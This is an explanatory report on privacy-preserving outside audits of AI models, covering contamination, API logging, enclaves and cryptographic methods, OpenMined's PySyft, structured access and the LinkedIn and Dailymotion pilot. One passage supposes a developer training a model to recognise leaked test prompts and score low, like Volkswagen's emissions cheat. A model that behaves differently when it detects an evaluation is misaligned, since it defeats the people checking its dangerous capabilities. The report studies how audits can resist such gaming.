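# Privacy-preserving third-party audits of AI models: proposals, pilots and uptake

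## Why outside auditors and AI companies both have secrets to protect

A third-party audit of an AI system is done by people who neither built the system nor work for its owner. Some auditors study data, such as records of what a video site recommended to its users. Others run evaluations, in which they send a model (the trained program that produces the answers) a set of test questions, called prompts, and score its answers. Governments, researchers and the companies themselves use the results to judge how capable a model is and whether it could help someone do harm.

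Access is the hardest part of an outside audit, because companies worry about their users' privacy, the security of their systems and the value of their intellectual property. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, note that the outside studies that go ahead typically need long legal agreements, a secure physical facility or tight limits on the questions. Since 2020 researchers have therefore proposed auditing with privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods for computing on data while limiting who learns what from it. A few organisations have tried this. LinkedIn and Dailymotion let outsiders study their recommendation systems, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute ran a joint test in 2024, and Google opened a Gemini model to two outside evaluators in 2026.

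Suppose an evaluator has written 1,000 unpublished prompts about dangerous biology, and a company has trained a model that it has not yet released. Both want to know how much the model would help someone trying to make a pathogen, but the evaluator does not want to give the company its prompts, and the company does not want to give the evaluator its model.

The company's main secret is the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights and the code can run the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars. The company may also want to hide the model's architecture, its training methods and how its safeguards work. A biology evaluator has good reason to ask for a version without safeguards, since only that version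 shows the most the model can do, but it would also do the most damage if it got out.

Evaluators want to keep their tests secret. Prompts about dangerous biology may contain information that should not circulate, and an auditing firm may regard its prompts as the product it sells. The most common worry, though, is benchmark contamination.

Benchmark contamination occurs when test questions leak into a model's training material. The model can then repeat remembered answers, so its score overstates its ability. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text containing up to 3,162 copies of a 5,000-problem mathematics test. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to 10 copies and were at the ceiling from about 100.

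When the same researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, the gain disappeared, which suggests memorization rather than better mathematics. Their largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have, so the thresholds may not carry over. If they do, they are mildly reassuring for the evaluator, because a company that logged the 1,000 prompts once and later trained on the log would add only one copy. Fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that follows the main one, needs far less repetition. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model that saw six benchmarks three times each during fine-tuning averaged 53.3% on them, against 42.5% for the same model fine-tuned only on clean data. How much this matters depends on how the score is used. *Contamination Inflates Scores but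 Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) covers 47 public models and reports that contamination raises scores but rarely changes rankings. That is reassuring for people who compare models with one another, but the biology evaluator wants to know the absolute level.

In the biology case, a high score is bad for the company, so a leak of the 1,000 prompts could lower the result. The company could train the model to refuse exactly those prompts and leave it helpful on others. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as steering-wheel position and speed, and ran cleaner during it.

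### What leaks under the ordinary arrangements

Most outside evaluators test a model by sending prompts through the company's API, the interface that business customers also use, so the weights stay with the company. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prompts arrive in plain text. The company's rules then determine how they are stored and used. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, but by default it keeps prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company by default keeps everything sent to its strongest models for at least 30 days, and automated systems search the stored text for harmful content, such as large numbers of questions about pathogens.

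Evaluators have already leaked much test data this way. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have passed test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 through channels that did not rule out training on it. The total was about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. Some test makers therefore withhold some of their data. The team behind ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and kept its fully private set away from commercial interfaces.

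API access puts few of the company's secrets at risk. If the API also returns the probabilities behind each word, an outsider can work out some hidden facts about the architecture, but Bucknall and colleagues think contracts could deal with that. The evaluator has more to worry about, because the answers don't show whether the model behind the API is the one the company will release.

If the company instead hands over the model's weights, the evaluator can run the model on their own machines and the company never sees the prompts. This is routine with open-weight models, which anyone can download. With an unreleased model, the company would be giving away its most valuable asset and relying on the evaluator's computer security from then on. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received readable weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models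 of its time) in order to keep a test secret. Some evaluators do get weights for other purposes, such as studying a model's internal activity, but they tend to work at the company or have close ties to it.

An evaluator can test the model in a secure room on the company's premises, which keeps the weights in the building and may let the evaluator see more of the model's internals than an API would show. But the evaluator has to enter the 1,000 prompts into a computer that the company controls, and that computer can record them as easily as an API server can. Bucknall and colleagues make this objection to every scheme that keeps the model on the developer's servers, whether its safeguards are technical, physical or legal.

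The remaining option is a contract in which the company promises not to keep logs. Such promises are already available commercially. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company promises not to keep eligible customers' prompts or answers after processing a request, except for images it flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Customers need approval first. The company may withdraw the option from a customer, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read flagged content. An evaluator who sends questions about pathogens all day could easily fall under that clause.

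A company can keep its privacy promise and still learn something about an evaluator's tests. OpenAI's newer system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns of misuse across a customer's requests and sends the company an alert that gives the type of activity but none of the text. The company could therefore learn that the evaluator was asking about biological weapons without seeing the questions.

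Anthropic changed its data retention policy several times within a few months. In August it defended 30-day logs as essential for catching attacks spread over many requests, while admitting that customers would dislike them, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In September it published *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), a plan to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls, with a zero-retention option in the meantime. By late November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026).

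The companies designed these schemes for banks and hospitals. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues could not tell whether developers applied zero retention to outside evaluations, and doubted that an evaluator could check. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing from Google's side in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that no-logging rules and contracts have long kept outsiders' test prompts confidential. That may well be true, but the model still processes the prompts on the company's computers, and only the company can see whether any data remains there.

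### What each technology hides

Privacy-enhancing technologies reduce how much auditors and AI companies have to trust each other. These technologies do different jobs, and structured transparency, a framework from 2020, is a way of combining them so that an outsider learns the agreed answer and nothing else.

Remote execution lets an outsider run code on the owner's data without seeing that data. The owner gives the outsider mock data, invented records with the same structure as the real ones, to write and test code on. The owner then reviews the code and, if it approves, runs it on the real data and returns only the result. Beers and Toner describe this as the core workflow of PySyft, open-source software by the nonprofit OpenMined. The owner's data and model stay hidden from the outsider, but the owner sees everything the outsider submits, so in the biology case the company would end up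 reading all 1,000 prompts. The outsider also has to trust the owner to run the approved code on the real data, and the owner has to trust its own reviewers to notice code that would leak data through the result.

Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset from whoever reads the published statistics. Near and He (2021), in *Differential Privacy for Databases*, present it as a way to write down privacy as an equation. Let M be a procedure that answers a question about a dataset with some randomness in the answer, let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let S be any set of possible answers. M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if

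Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. That factor is about 1.11 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.72 when ε is 1. At ε = 0 the data have no influence on the outcome, which makes it perfectly private but useless.

Suppose an auditor asks how many of the company's users have asked about a certain pathogen. One user changes that count by at most 1, so the company can meet the definition of differential privacy by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is about 10 users at ε = 0.1 and about 1 user at ε = 1. Privacy losses add up over repeated questions, so two answers at ε = 0.5 give a total loss of at most 1. A data owner can set a privacy budget, which caps the total loss from all queries. Because the protection depends so heavily on these numbers, Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote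 official US guidance on judging such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. Everyone must still trust whoever holds the raw data and adds the noise. The method does not protect the model's weights or the evaluator's prompts.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip or virtual machine whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed report of which software the enclave is running, which the company and the evaluator each check before sending anything. The company then sends in the model's weights, the evaluator sends in the 1,000 prompts, the model runs inside the enclave, and only the agreed result comes out. This hides the weights from the evaluator, the prompts from the company, and both from the cloud provider. Both sides must trust that the chip maker and the cloud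 provider will not collude against them, that the chip has no exploitable flaw, and that the software inside does not send data out.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without a protected machine, by exchanging messages that don't reveal anyone's input. In the textbook example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One common method splits each secret number into random pieces, so that 25 might become 904 and −879, and gives each party one piece. A single piece doesn't reveal the number, but the parties can do additions on their pieces separately and combine the results at the end. Multiplications require extra messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications. The method hides the weights from the evaluator and the prompts from the company. Both sides must trust the mathematics,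 and in the most efficient versions each must also trust the other to follow the protocol. Rajore and colleagues add that everyone has to know the model's architecture, which some companies would consider secret.

With homomorphic encryption, one party computes on data that it cannot read. The evaluator encrypts the prompts and keeps the key. The company runs its model on the encrypted prompts and returns encrypted answers, which only the evaluator can decrypt. The company cannot read the prompts or the answers, and it keeps its weights. Encryption alone does not show that the company used the right model, so the evaluator has to trust that it did. Arithmetic on encrypted numbers is also far slower than ordinary arithmetic. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists homomorphic encryption among techniques that for several decades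 have promised to let parties collaborate on data without sharing it.

A zero-knowledge proof can show an evaluator that it is testing the right model. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The company could publish a commitment to its weights, a sealed fingerprint that it cannot later alter, and then prove for each answer that the model with that fingerprint produced it. The evaluator would learn nothing about the weights but would know that the company had not swapped models during the test. The company would still see the evaluator's prompts, because it needs them to compute the answers and the proof. Bucknall and colleagues found this limitation in two auditing proposals from 2024, both of which assumed that the model's owner could watch the entire audit. The evaluator must also trust the mathematics and find another way to establish that the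 company will release the model it committed to.

### Two meanings of "cryptographic"

Isaac and colleagues describe the 2026 Gemini test as confining the evaluation to a cryptographic "box", and Trask and colleagues write of cryptographic guarantees. The technology in both cases was an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and cryptographically signs its attestation report, but it has to decrypt the weights and prompts to use them. The keys stay secret only if the manufacturer built the chip well and guards its own certification keys. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that if the chip's secrets leak, the root of trust breaks.

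Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption rely on mathematics to protect secrets. The other side never holds the secret in readable form, so a dishonest company or a corrupt chip maker would gain nothing by opening its own hardware. An attacker would have to break the cryptography or find a mistake in the software. Zero-knowledge proofs have a similar mathematical basis. Differential privacy also has a mathematical proof, but it covers only the published answer, not who saw the raw data used to produce it.

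Multi-party computation, the mathematical kind of protection, is much slower than an enclave. Rajore and colleagues timed Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One test item took 0.053 seconds on an ordinary machine, 0.054 seconds in an enclave and 12.3 seconds with multi-party computation, about 230 times as long. The two machines running the multi-party computation also had to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes to get through 5,153 items. At that rate, the evaluator's 1,000 prompts would take under three and a half hours and about 39,000 gigabytes of traffic, which is tolerable for a single test of a small model. The measurements date from 2024, and frontier models are many times larger. An evaluator could reasonably prefer the enclave on these figures, but would then have to trust the chip maker.

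A company that signs a no-logging contract and a company that uses an enclave can both say they hold no copy of the evaluator's prompts, but the first claim rests on the company's word alone. Such arrangements differ in what they hide, whom they hide it from, and whether they rely on a promise, secure hardware or a cryptographic proof.

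## Structured transparency, the framework behind the pilots

In December 2020, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues at OpenMined and the University of Oxford named these differences in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. Medical research and many public services depend on sensitive data. They think the choice between sharing this data and risking misuse, or keeping it private and losing the benefit, is less forced than it looks.

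A system is structurally transparent to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who may learn what, when they may learn it, and how they may use it. A secret ballot does this fairly well, because everyone learns the totals but nobody learns how a neighbour voted. The idea builds on the work of Helen Nissenbaum, who argued that people care most about whether information flows in a way that suits the setting. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about an illness would object if the same facts reached an employer.

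Three problems get in the way. The first is the copy problem, which is that whoever receives information can reuse it or pass it on. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of DukeMTMC, a public dataset that included the faces of people who had not given permission. Its makers withdrew it after a controversy, but copies stayed online and researchers kept publishing papers based on it. The second is the bundling problem, which is that people often have to reveal extra information to prove one fact, as when someone shows a barman a whole driving licence to prove their age. A trusted third party can help with both, but then somebody has to watch the third party, which *Syft 0.5* calls the recursive oversight problem. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) later added the edit problem,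 which is that the recipient of an audited model cannot tell whether its owner has changed it since the audit.

The biology test has all four problems. The evaluator wants one number, but ordinary access exposes either the model or the prompts, and whoever receives them can keep a copy. If both sides gave their secrets to a testing laboratory, it would hold both the model and the prompts. The company could also change the model afterwards.

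Trask and colleagues argue that software can deal with bundling and recursive oversight, because an auditor who computes on hidden data can check a fact without seeing the data behind it. They say nobody can ever truly solve the copying problem. They conclude, more modestly than their title suggests, that the tools improve the available trade-offs between privacy and usefulness, but that law and social pressure are still needed. In an appendix they add that physical actions leak information whatever the software does; a taxi driver, for example, has to know the address. By the same reasoning, a government that postponed a model's release after a confidential biology test would reveal roughly how the test went.

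### The five parts, applied to the biology test

The authors divide the work of enforcing a flow of information into five parts.

Input privacy means that people can process information they cannot read, as a postal service carries a sealed letter. The framework's tools for this include multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption and secure enclaves. In the biology test, input privacy has to cover both the prompts and the weights.

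Output privacy means that the person who gets the result cannot work backwards from it to the inputs. The main tool for this is differential privacy, but it protects neither weights nor prompts. In the biology test, the two sides would therefore do better to agree on a short result, such as a single score, which reveals little. The full answers would show the company roughly what the questions were.

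Input verification lets a recipient check where information came from, or that it has a certain property, usually using digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs. For example, someone buying alcohol could prove their age without showing a name or address. The structured transparency paper called these tools perhaps the most promising of all and the least used. The biology evaluator wants this kind of evidence about the weights, and the company may want evidence that the prompts come from the evaluator it approved.

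Output verification checks the computation itself, for instance that all 1,000 prompts went in and that the agreed scoring code produced the result. The paper is least specific about this component. It says auditors could combine such checks with input privacy to test a bank's credit-scoring algorithm for fairness without making the algorithm public, but it names no particular tool. An enclave's attestation provides part of this verification.

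Flow governance determines who can change the rules for an information flow. An everyday example is a safety-deposit box that opens only with several keys. The framework's digital equivalent is multi-party computation, in which the parties holding pieces of the data control it jointly. With good governance, the company could not rerun the 1,000 prompts for its own purposes, and the evaluator could not add 500 more on another subject.

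Not every case needs all five. The paper also discusses a power company that wants statistics from household smart meters, and concludes that verification is probably unnecessary there because nobody gains by falsifying the data. The biology test is harder because the company benefits from a low score and could get one by substituting a weaker model. The evaluator therefore needs both verification and secrecy, which are hard to combine because the usual way to prove that something is genuine is to show it.

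Hall and colleagues, who included Trask, checked an early version of PySyft against each of the five parts. In their demonstration, one person had a private image of a handwritten digit and wanted to classify it with another person's private neural network. With homomorphic encryption throughout, this small computation took 4.17 seconds. It took 0.097 seconds when the image's owner ran the first layers of the network on their own machine and encrypted only the output, which also cut the size of the encrypted message by about half. But the image's owner then held part of the model, and Hall and colleagues warn that sharing too many layers exposes it to theft. Output verification was also weak, because the user had to rely on the authority that had vouched for the model's owner. The team conceded that this was not fine-grained trust.

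### How OpenMined turned the framework into an audit

In *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency*, OpenMined said it was still testing its thesis that such techniques could make audits possible without exposing algorithms or data. By June 2023, it had published an audit procedure as a tutorial, *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*.

The tutorial starts from three existing kinds of access. A company can release its model and data, bring auditors on site, or build an API that answers certain questions. On-site access can be strict. At the US government's research data centres, a researcher with special sworn status leaves all electronics outside, analyses the data on a secure computer, submits the code to an employee and goes home without the results. An API is cheaper and reaches more people, but it answers only the questions its builders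 foresaw, so a company whose auditors had many new questions would have to keep hiring engineers to extend it.

OpenMined's alternative uses remote execution to make an API that auditors extend themselves. The tutorial's example is an audit of a log of prompts and answers from GPT-2, an old OpenAI language model. The model's owner starts a server and loads the real log and a mock log onto it. The auditor opens an account, downloads the mock log, uses it to write code that scores the answers for toxicity, and submits the code as a proposal. The owner reads the code, discusses any changes, runs it on the real log and approves the request. The auditor then downloads the toxicity scores.

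PySyft's manual explains the process using an invented cancer researcher, Rachel, and data owner, Owen. In OpenMined's *Part 3*, the chapter on proposing a study, Rachel attaches a description of her purpose, because Owen would otherwise have to guess it from her code. The request ties her code to named datasets and can cap the number of runs. She gets an error if she tries to run the code before Owen approves it. In OpenMined's *Part 4*, the chapter on review, Owen checks the code for privacy leaks and malicious instructions, runs it on the mock data and then on the real data, and looks at both results before approving.

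The order of those last steps matters for an audit. Owen has good reason to inspect the result before releasing it, since it might expose a patient. But a company that follows the same steps sees the audit's findings before deciding whether to release them, and nothing in the workflow stops it from withholding embarrassing ones. Owners can also set a policy that approves requests automatically, which would commit them in advance as long as they don't change the policy.

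The manual's workflow has stayed the same through several rewrites of the software. The newer client, listed as *syft client* on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, works through Google Drive and keeps the same sequence of mock data, submitted job, approval and shared result. Much of the work in between was practical. OpenMined lists problems that academic papers had largely overlooked, such as how to avoid opening new holes in a company's firewall and what to do when two organisations update the software at different times.

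### What the setups cost and allow

OpenMined proposed five setups for an AI company to choose from based on its budget, how much the two sides trust each other, and the kind of question the auditor has. None requires the company to trust the auditor. The GPT-2 tutorial covers only Setup 1, the cheapest. The table lists three of the five alongside the older kinds of access.

| Arrangement | Cost | Trust it requires | Questions it allows |
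|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the model | Auditor needs engineers and possibly large computers | Owner must trust the auditor not to leak or reuse the copy | Almost any, though the copy may drift from the model in use |
| On-site access | Travel for the auditor, hosting for the owner | Owner vets the auditor in person | Many, within the owner's rules |
| Fixed API | Low per question, high for each new type of question | Auditor must trust that the API serves the real model | Only those the API supports |
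| Setup 1 | Lowest of the five setups | Auditor must trust that the data are genuine | Questions about stored data, such as training data or user logs |
| Setup 3 | Higher | Somewhat less, with the first added checks | More types of question about the model |
| Setup 5 | Higher still | Least, because faking or swapping assets becomes very difficult | As wide as Setup 3 |

In the terms of the 2020 framework, Setup 1 gives the owner input privacy but the auditor hardly any verification. An auditor who never sees the log cannot tell whether someone deleted the worst conversations from it. Setup 1 also does not suit the biology test, because it only allows audits of stored data and the evaluator wants to ask a model new questions.

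OpenMined turned to secure enclaves for audits that combine several parties' secrets. The tutorial argues that AI audits are really about people, so an auditor who wants to measure harm needs data from other organisations, such as hospitals. A video service, for example, may know which film someone watched before bed but not how they slept. It is hard to find a middleman to hold the combined data, because few organisations know both medicine and banking well enough to look after a hospital's and a bank's records, and those that do probably compete with one of them. An enclave can replace the middleman, and each organisation that puts data in becomes a "shareholder" with a veto over any use of its data.

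OpenMined left several practical questions open, including how shareholders would judge requests involving data they cannot see, and how consumers would later know that a product runs the audited model. To address the consumer question, Bluemke and colleagues suggest a public registry of audited models, which users could use to check cryptographically that a prediction came from a listed model. Even the software for Setup 1 took time to mature. *OpenMined*, a case study in the UK government's collection of AI assurance techniques, states that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight, but also that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help.

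### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, a paper on the theory behind API access, Shevlane (2022) proposes that developers let people use an AI system without giving them enough information to rebuild or alter it. He compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. The developer needs use controls, which determine who may do what with the system, and further controls that stop users from bypassing these by modifying or reproducing it. His main example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. OpenAI allowed customers to extract keywords with it, banned spam, and judged sensitive uses such as social media posts case by case.

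Shevlane distinguishes structured access, which governs what people can do with a system, from structured transparency, which governs what they know about it. He thinks the difference matters because a model is a tool as well as a piece of information. Selective disclosure works for facts, such as how many warheads a country has, but works badly for know-how, because no amount of know-how permits only the good uses. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could then either get no text or find substitute code online and get unrestricted output. A developer also cannot take back information once it is out, but can close a user's account.

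Structured transparency and structured access overlap more than Shevlane implies. The 2020 definition of structured transparency already covers what people may do with their knowledge. Shevlane also suggests that an outside researcher could upload a tool for studying a model's internals, which the developer would run before sending back the results. That is close to the PySyft workflow, and OpenMined describes its API as a version of structured access that users can customise.

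The difference shows in the biology test. Under structured access, the company would give the evaluator an account, perhaps with fewer safeguards than usual, and monitor how they used it. Controls on use depend on this monitoring, but the evaluator wants to keep the prompts hidden from the company. Shevlane, citing the 2020 paper, notes that monitoring can preserve privacy, but he lists users' privacy among the problems still to solve. Structured access protects the company and the public from the user, but an evaluator with a secret test also needs protection from the company.

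### Who decides which questions to ask

Trask and colleagues separate what an ideal flow of information would be from how to enforce it, and they address only enforcement. They acknowledge that a malicious company could train an algorithm on encrypted data, apply differential privacy correctly and still use what it learned to manipulate people, and they write that one must always ask "ideal for whom?"

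An audit can likewise protect both sides' secrets and still test the wrong version of the model. Suppose the biology evaluator asks to test the model without its safeguards, and the company approves only the version with them. The attestation is correct and the score is exact, but the score is for the version with safeguards. OpenMined criticized fixed APIs because a company can decide which audits they support and reject the rest as too expensive. A flexible API removes expense as an excuse, but the company can still refuse. Beers and Toner confirm that in OpenMined's deployments up to early 2025, owners could approve or deny every research question.

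Defenders of the framework reply that flow governance can be shared. In the 2020 paper, funders or groups that safeguard vulnerable people could hold part of the control over sensitive data. Bluemke and colleagues extend this to AI models, which researchers could study only when several parties approve. Sharing control guards well against misuse but does much less about refusal, because each additional party with a veto can also refuse access.

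The voting rule strongly affects how many audits go ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that five parties share control of a model and each independently approves 80% of proposed audits. If all five must agree, about 33% of proposals go through (0.8⁵). If any three are enough, about 94% do. Cryptography can support either rule, since a secret can be split so that any three of five holders can use it together. But OpenMined's shareholders each have a veto, as did Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in their 2024 test.

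Under majority rule, the other parties could outvote the company on decisions about its own model. The company would have to store the weights, encrypted or split into pieces, where those parties could use them without its consent, and trust the parties not to collude to take the model. Someone would also have to choose the other parties, and if the company chose them all, it would give up very little control.

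The parties would also need to understand what they were voting on. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, by a designer who worked on OpenMined's software, describes interviews and workshops held between 2021 and 2023 with AI laboratories, NGOs, policy advisers and academics. The designer built prototypes in which the parties could read a project's purpose, chat and vote on each computation. Even where the enclave worked as intended, collaborations struggled with the burden of governance, unclear policies and security guarantees that people found hard to interpret. This is one practitioner's account, without counts or transcripts, but it fits the manual, where even a simple study needs a written explanation before the data owner can judge it.

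Shevlane faces the same objection, that his scheme concentrates power in the developers' hands. He answers that open release would not spread that power either, because it lets everyone use a model as they like but gives them no say in how others use it. He would prefer that governments or independent civil society bodies set the standards for access, including a minimum for outside researchers, or that a central body host many developers' models and decide who may do what with them. Beers and Toner also look to legislation for cases where an owner refuses.

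## The Christchurch Call pilot at LinkedIn and Dailymotion

In 2023 OpenMined tried the PySyft workflow on real data from two social media companies. The project grew out of a terrorist attack on 15 March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. New Zealand's government later found that online content had helped to radicalise him, according to the UK government's case study *OpenMined*. Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, responded with the Christchurch Call, in which governments and internet companies commit to eliminating terrorist and violent extremist content online.

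The participants also promised to examine whether recommender systems, the software that picks and orders what each user sees in a feed, drive users towards such content. Three years later, the promise had produced few visible results. At the Call's summit in September 2022, several speakers complained that outsiders still could not audit these systems because they had no data, according to InternetNZ's *Realising the potential of the Christchurch Call*.

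At the same summit, Ardern announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, a partnership of New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft to fund and test OpenMined's software. The partners expected to spend about US$1.5 million over roughly nine months, according to AmCham New Zealand's *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (2022), a reposted copy of the announcement. OpenMined reported that Microsoft pledged $500,000 of research support. The partners planned to build the software, test it on synthetic data, and then let trusted partners run it on real data. They wrote that the initiative would not reveal everything about the effects of algorithms, but would help researchers access the data.

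### What became of Twitter's part

Twitter had the leading role at first. In January 2022, eight months before the summit, OpenMined announced a partnership with Twitter's ML Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, which had recently published a study of how Twitter's feed amplified political content. Under the September plan, that team would supply the proof of concept, in which outside partners would use the software to rerun the study on Twitter's data and see whether they got the same results.

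Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter a few weeks after the summit, and accounts of what followed differ. In his *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (November 2023), Andrew Trask, who leads OpenMined, wrote that the organisation had worked with LinkedIn, Dailymotion and X (Twitter's new name) to deploy its software on their production recommender systems so that outside researchers could study them. Beers and Toner also mention a "similar" collaboration with Twitter. But the UK government's case study lists two deployments, at LinkedIn and Dailymotion, and all of the project's published findings come from those two.

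The accounts are compatible if OpenMined did some work with Twitter, perhaps even installing the software, but no outside researcher completed a study there. This is the most likely reading, though nobody involved has confirmed it. The published results do not include the promised replication, which would have been a good test of the method because the researchers could have compared their answer with a known one.

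X has since published code for its recommender system, a different approach to transparency. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the public code that runs when the platform serves posts to users, and identifies 13 places where it depends on a model, service, list of labels or setting that X left out. An auditor can therefore read much of the logic but cannot reproduce what the system does. The researchers in the LinkedIn and Dailymotion pilot, by contrast, could count what the systems had shown people but had no access to the systems themselves.

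### The rival proposal: researchers inside the companies

Another group of researchers, from an expert group of the Global Partnership on AI, had proposed a way to study recommender systems without new software. The Partnership is an international body that brings governments and AI experts together. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and Pedreschi, 2021) proposed that outsiders work with a company's own staff to study how its system affects users. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea further.

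They are concerned about how a recommender system learns. It tracks what each user clicks on, shares or ignores, and offers more of what the user engaged with. But users can only react to items the system has shown them, so its earlier choices shape what it learns next. In theory, this could gradually narrow the range of content a user sees. The content might also become more extreme, since people are somewhat more likely to share angry or partisan messages.

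Outside researchers have trouble testing whether recommender systems push people towards extremes. YouTube's public data interface, for instance, gives the recommendations for an anonymous viewer with no history, so researchers can't use it to study how recommendations change with a person's history. Some researchers have used automated accounts that click on whatever the site suggests, which few people do. Others have recruited volunteers, who may differ from the users most at risk. Knott and colleagues think these weaknesses partly explain why outside studies disagree.

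The companies have a much better tool, the A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to different versions of the system and compare what the groups do. Because the assignment is random, a difference between large groups is very probably an effect of the system. Twitter's amplification study worked this way. When Twitter introduced its learned feed in 2016, it kept some users on a reverse chronological feed, and its researchers later compared over 11 million of those users with over 46 million who had the learned feed. Users with the learned feed were often more than twice as likely to see political posts. In every country but one, the system amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones. It generally amplified the far left and far right less than moderates.

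Knott and colleagues wanted companies to run such studies on terrorist and violent extremist content. Outside researchers and company staff would agree on a design under a non-disclosure agreement and register it in advance, so that the company could not publish only the flattering results. Researchers "embedded" in the company would then help carry out the study and check that it followed the design. Both sides would publish a scientific paper together. The company's lawyers and managers would have to approve the plan, and the details would vary by company.

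This plan needs no privacy technology. Knott and colleagues saw no danger to personal information in Twitter's study, because the published figures were all aggregated over very large groups. They saw no danger to trade secrets either, because the study described the feed's effects and revealed nothing about how it worked. They called privacy-enhancing technologies potentially very valuable and looked forward to taking part in the initiative. But they insisted that the software was no substitute for talking to a company's engineers, and that those talks should begin immediately, while OpenMined was still building it. The risk was that companies and governments would spend a year or two on infrastructure before answering a question they could already answer.

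Supporters of remote access could reply that embedding researchers does not scale. Each study needs its own negotiations, and someone has to vet the researchers and draw up contracts because they may see confidential material. Under the initiative's plan, easier access would let many researchers run many different studies, some across several platforms. Trask told the senators that a company has to decide whether it trusts a researcher who will see its data, but if the researcher will see only the answer, the company can instead decide whether the question deserves one.

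Trask used the example of finding out whether an AI system harms its users' mental health. Like the example in OpenMined's tutorial, this requires medical records as well as the platform's own records. A researcher cannot answer the question by visiting the platform's headquarters. Trask argued that, with the right mix of technologies, a researcher in a New York apartment could answer it without seeing either dataset.

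Beers and Toner report that the arrangement at Dailymotion spared both sides an extensive legal review. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* adds that the arrangement relieved the researchers of legal liability because they never saw the underlying data.

Both the initiative and the experts' earlier efforts moved slowly. The first phase ended almost fourteen months after the announcement, instead of the planned nine, and the technical report came out in 2024. The experts had spent the year before the announcement in talks with several companies about their own study, without producing a pilot. Knott and colleagues presented the initiative as a pilot of the kind they had been calling for.

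The two approaches could also be combined. Knott and colleagues point out that their study could use stored records from an old A/B test, as Twitter's study did. They thought this might even be the better option for terrorist content, because companies delete such content as soon as they identify it, while old logs may still show how users reacted before anyone noticed it. If a company put those logs on a PySyft server, along with records of who was in which test group, outsiders could measure cause and effect without access to the company's offices.

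### What ran in 2023

The phase finished on 11 November 2023. By then, OpenMined had installed its software at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and at the French video site Dailymotion. Four external researchers, three working from the United States and one from the United Kingdom, had queried the two companies' logs. One researcher began by gathering descriptive statistics from both datasets that the others could build on in their own projects.

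LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows, each recording the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session, according to OpenDP, a project that makes open-source software for differential privacy. LinkedIn required the researchers to write their queries with that software, and its data managers set a privacy budget for each query, which the server enforced automatically. The researchers could not study lower-ranked posts because the data included only the top one.

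Dailymotion provided about 10 million recommendation records. Each included a video's ID, title and tags, how strongly the site had recommended it, which of three algorithms had made the recommendation, and the video's "suggestiveness score", an internal rating that combines signals of violence and of sexual content. The researchers proposed a topic, explained their method and submitted code, and Dailymotion's data governance team reviewed each query by hand before allowing it to run.

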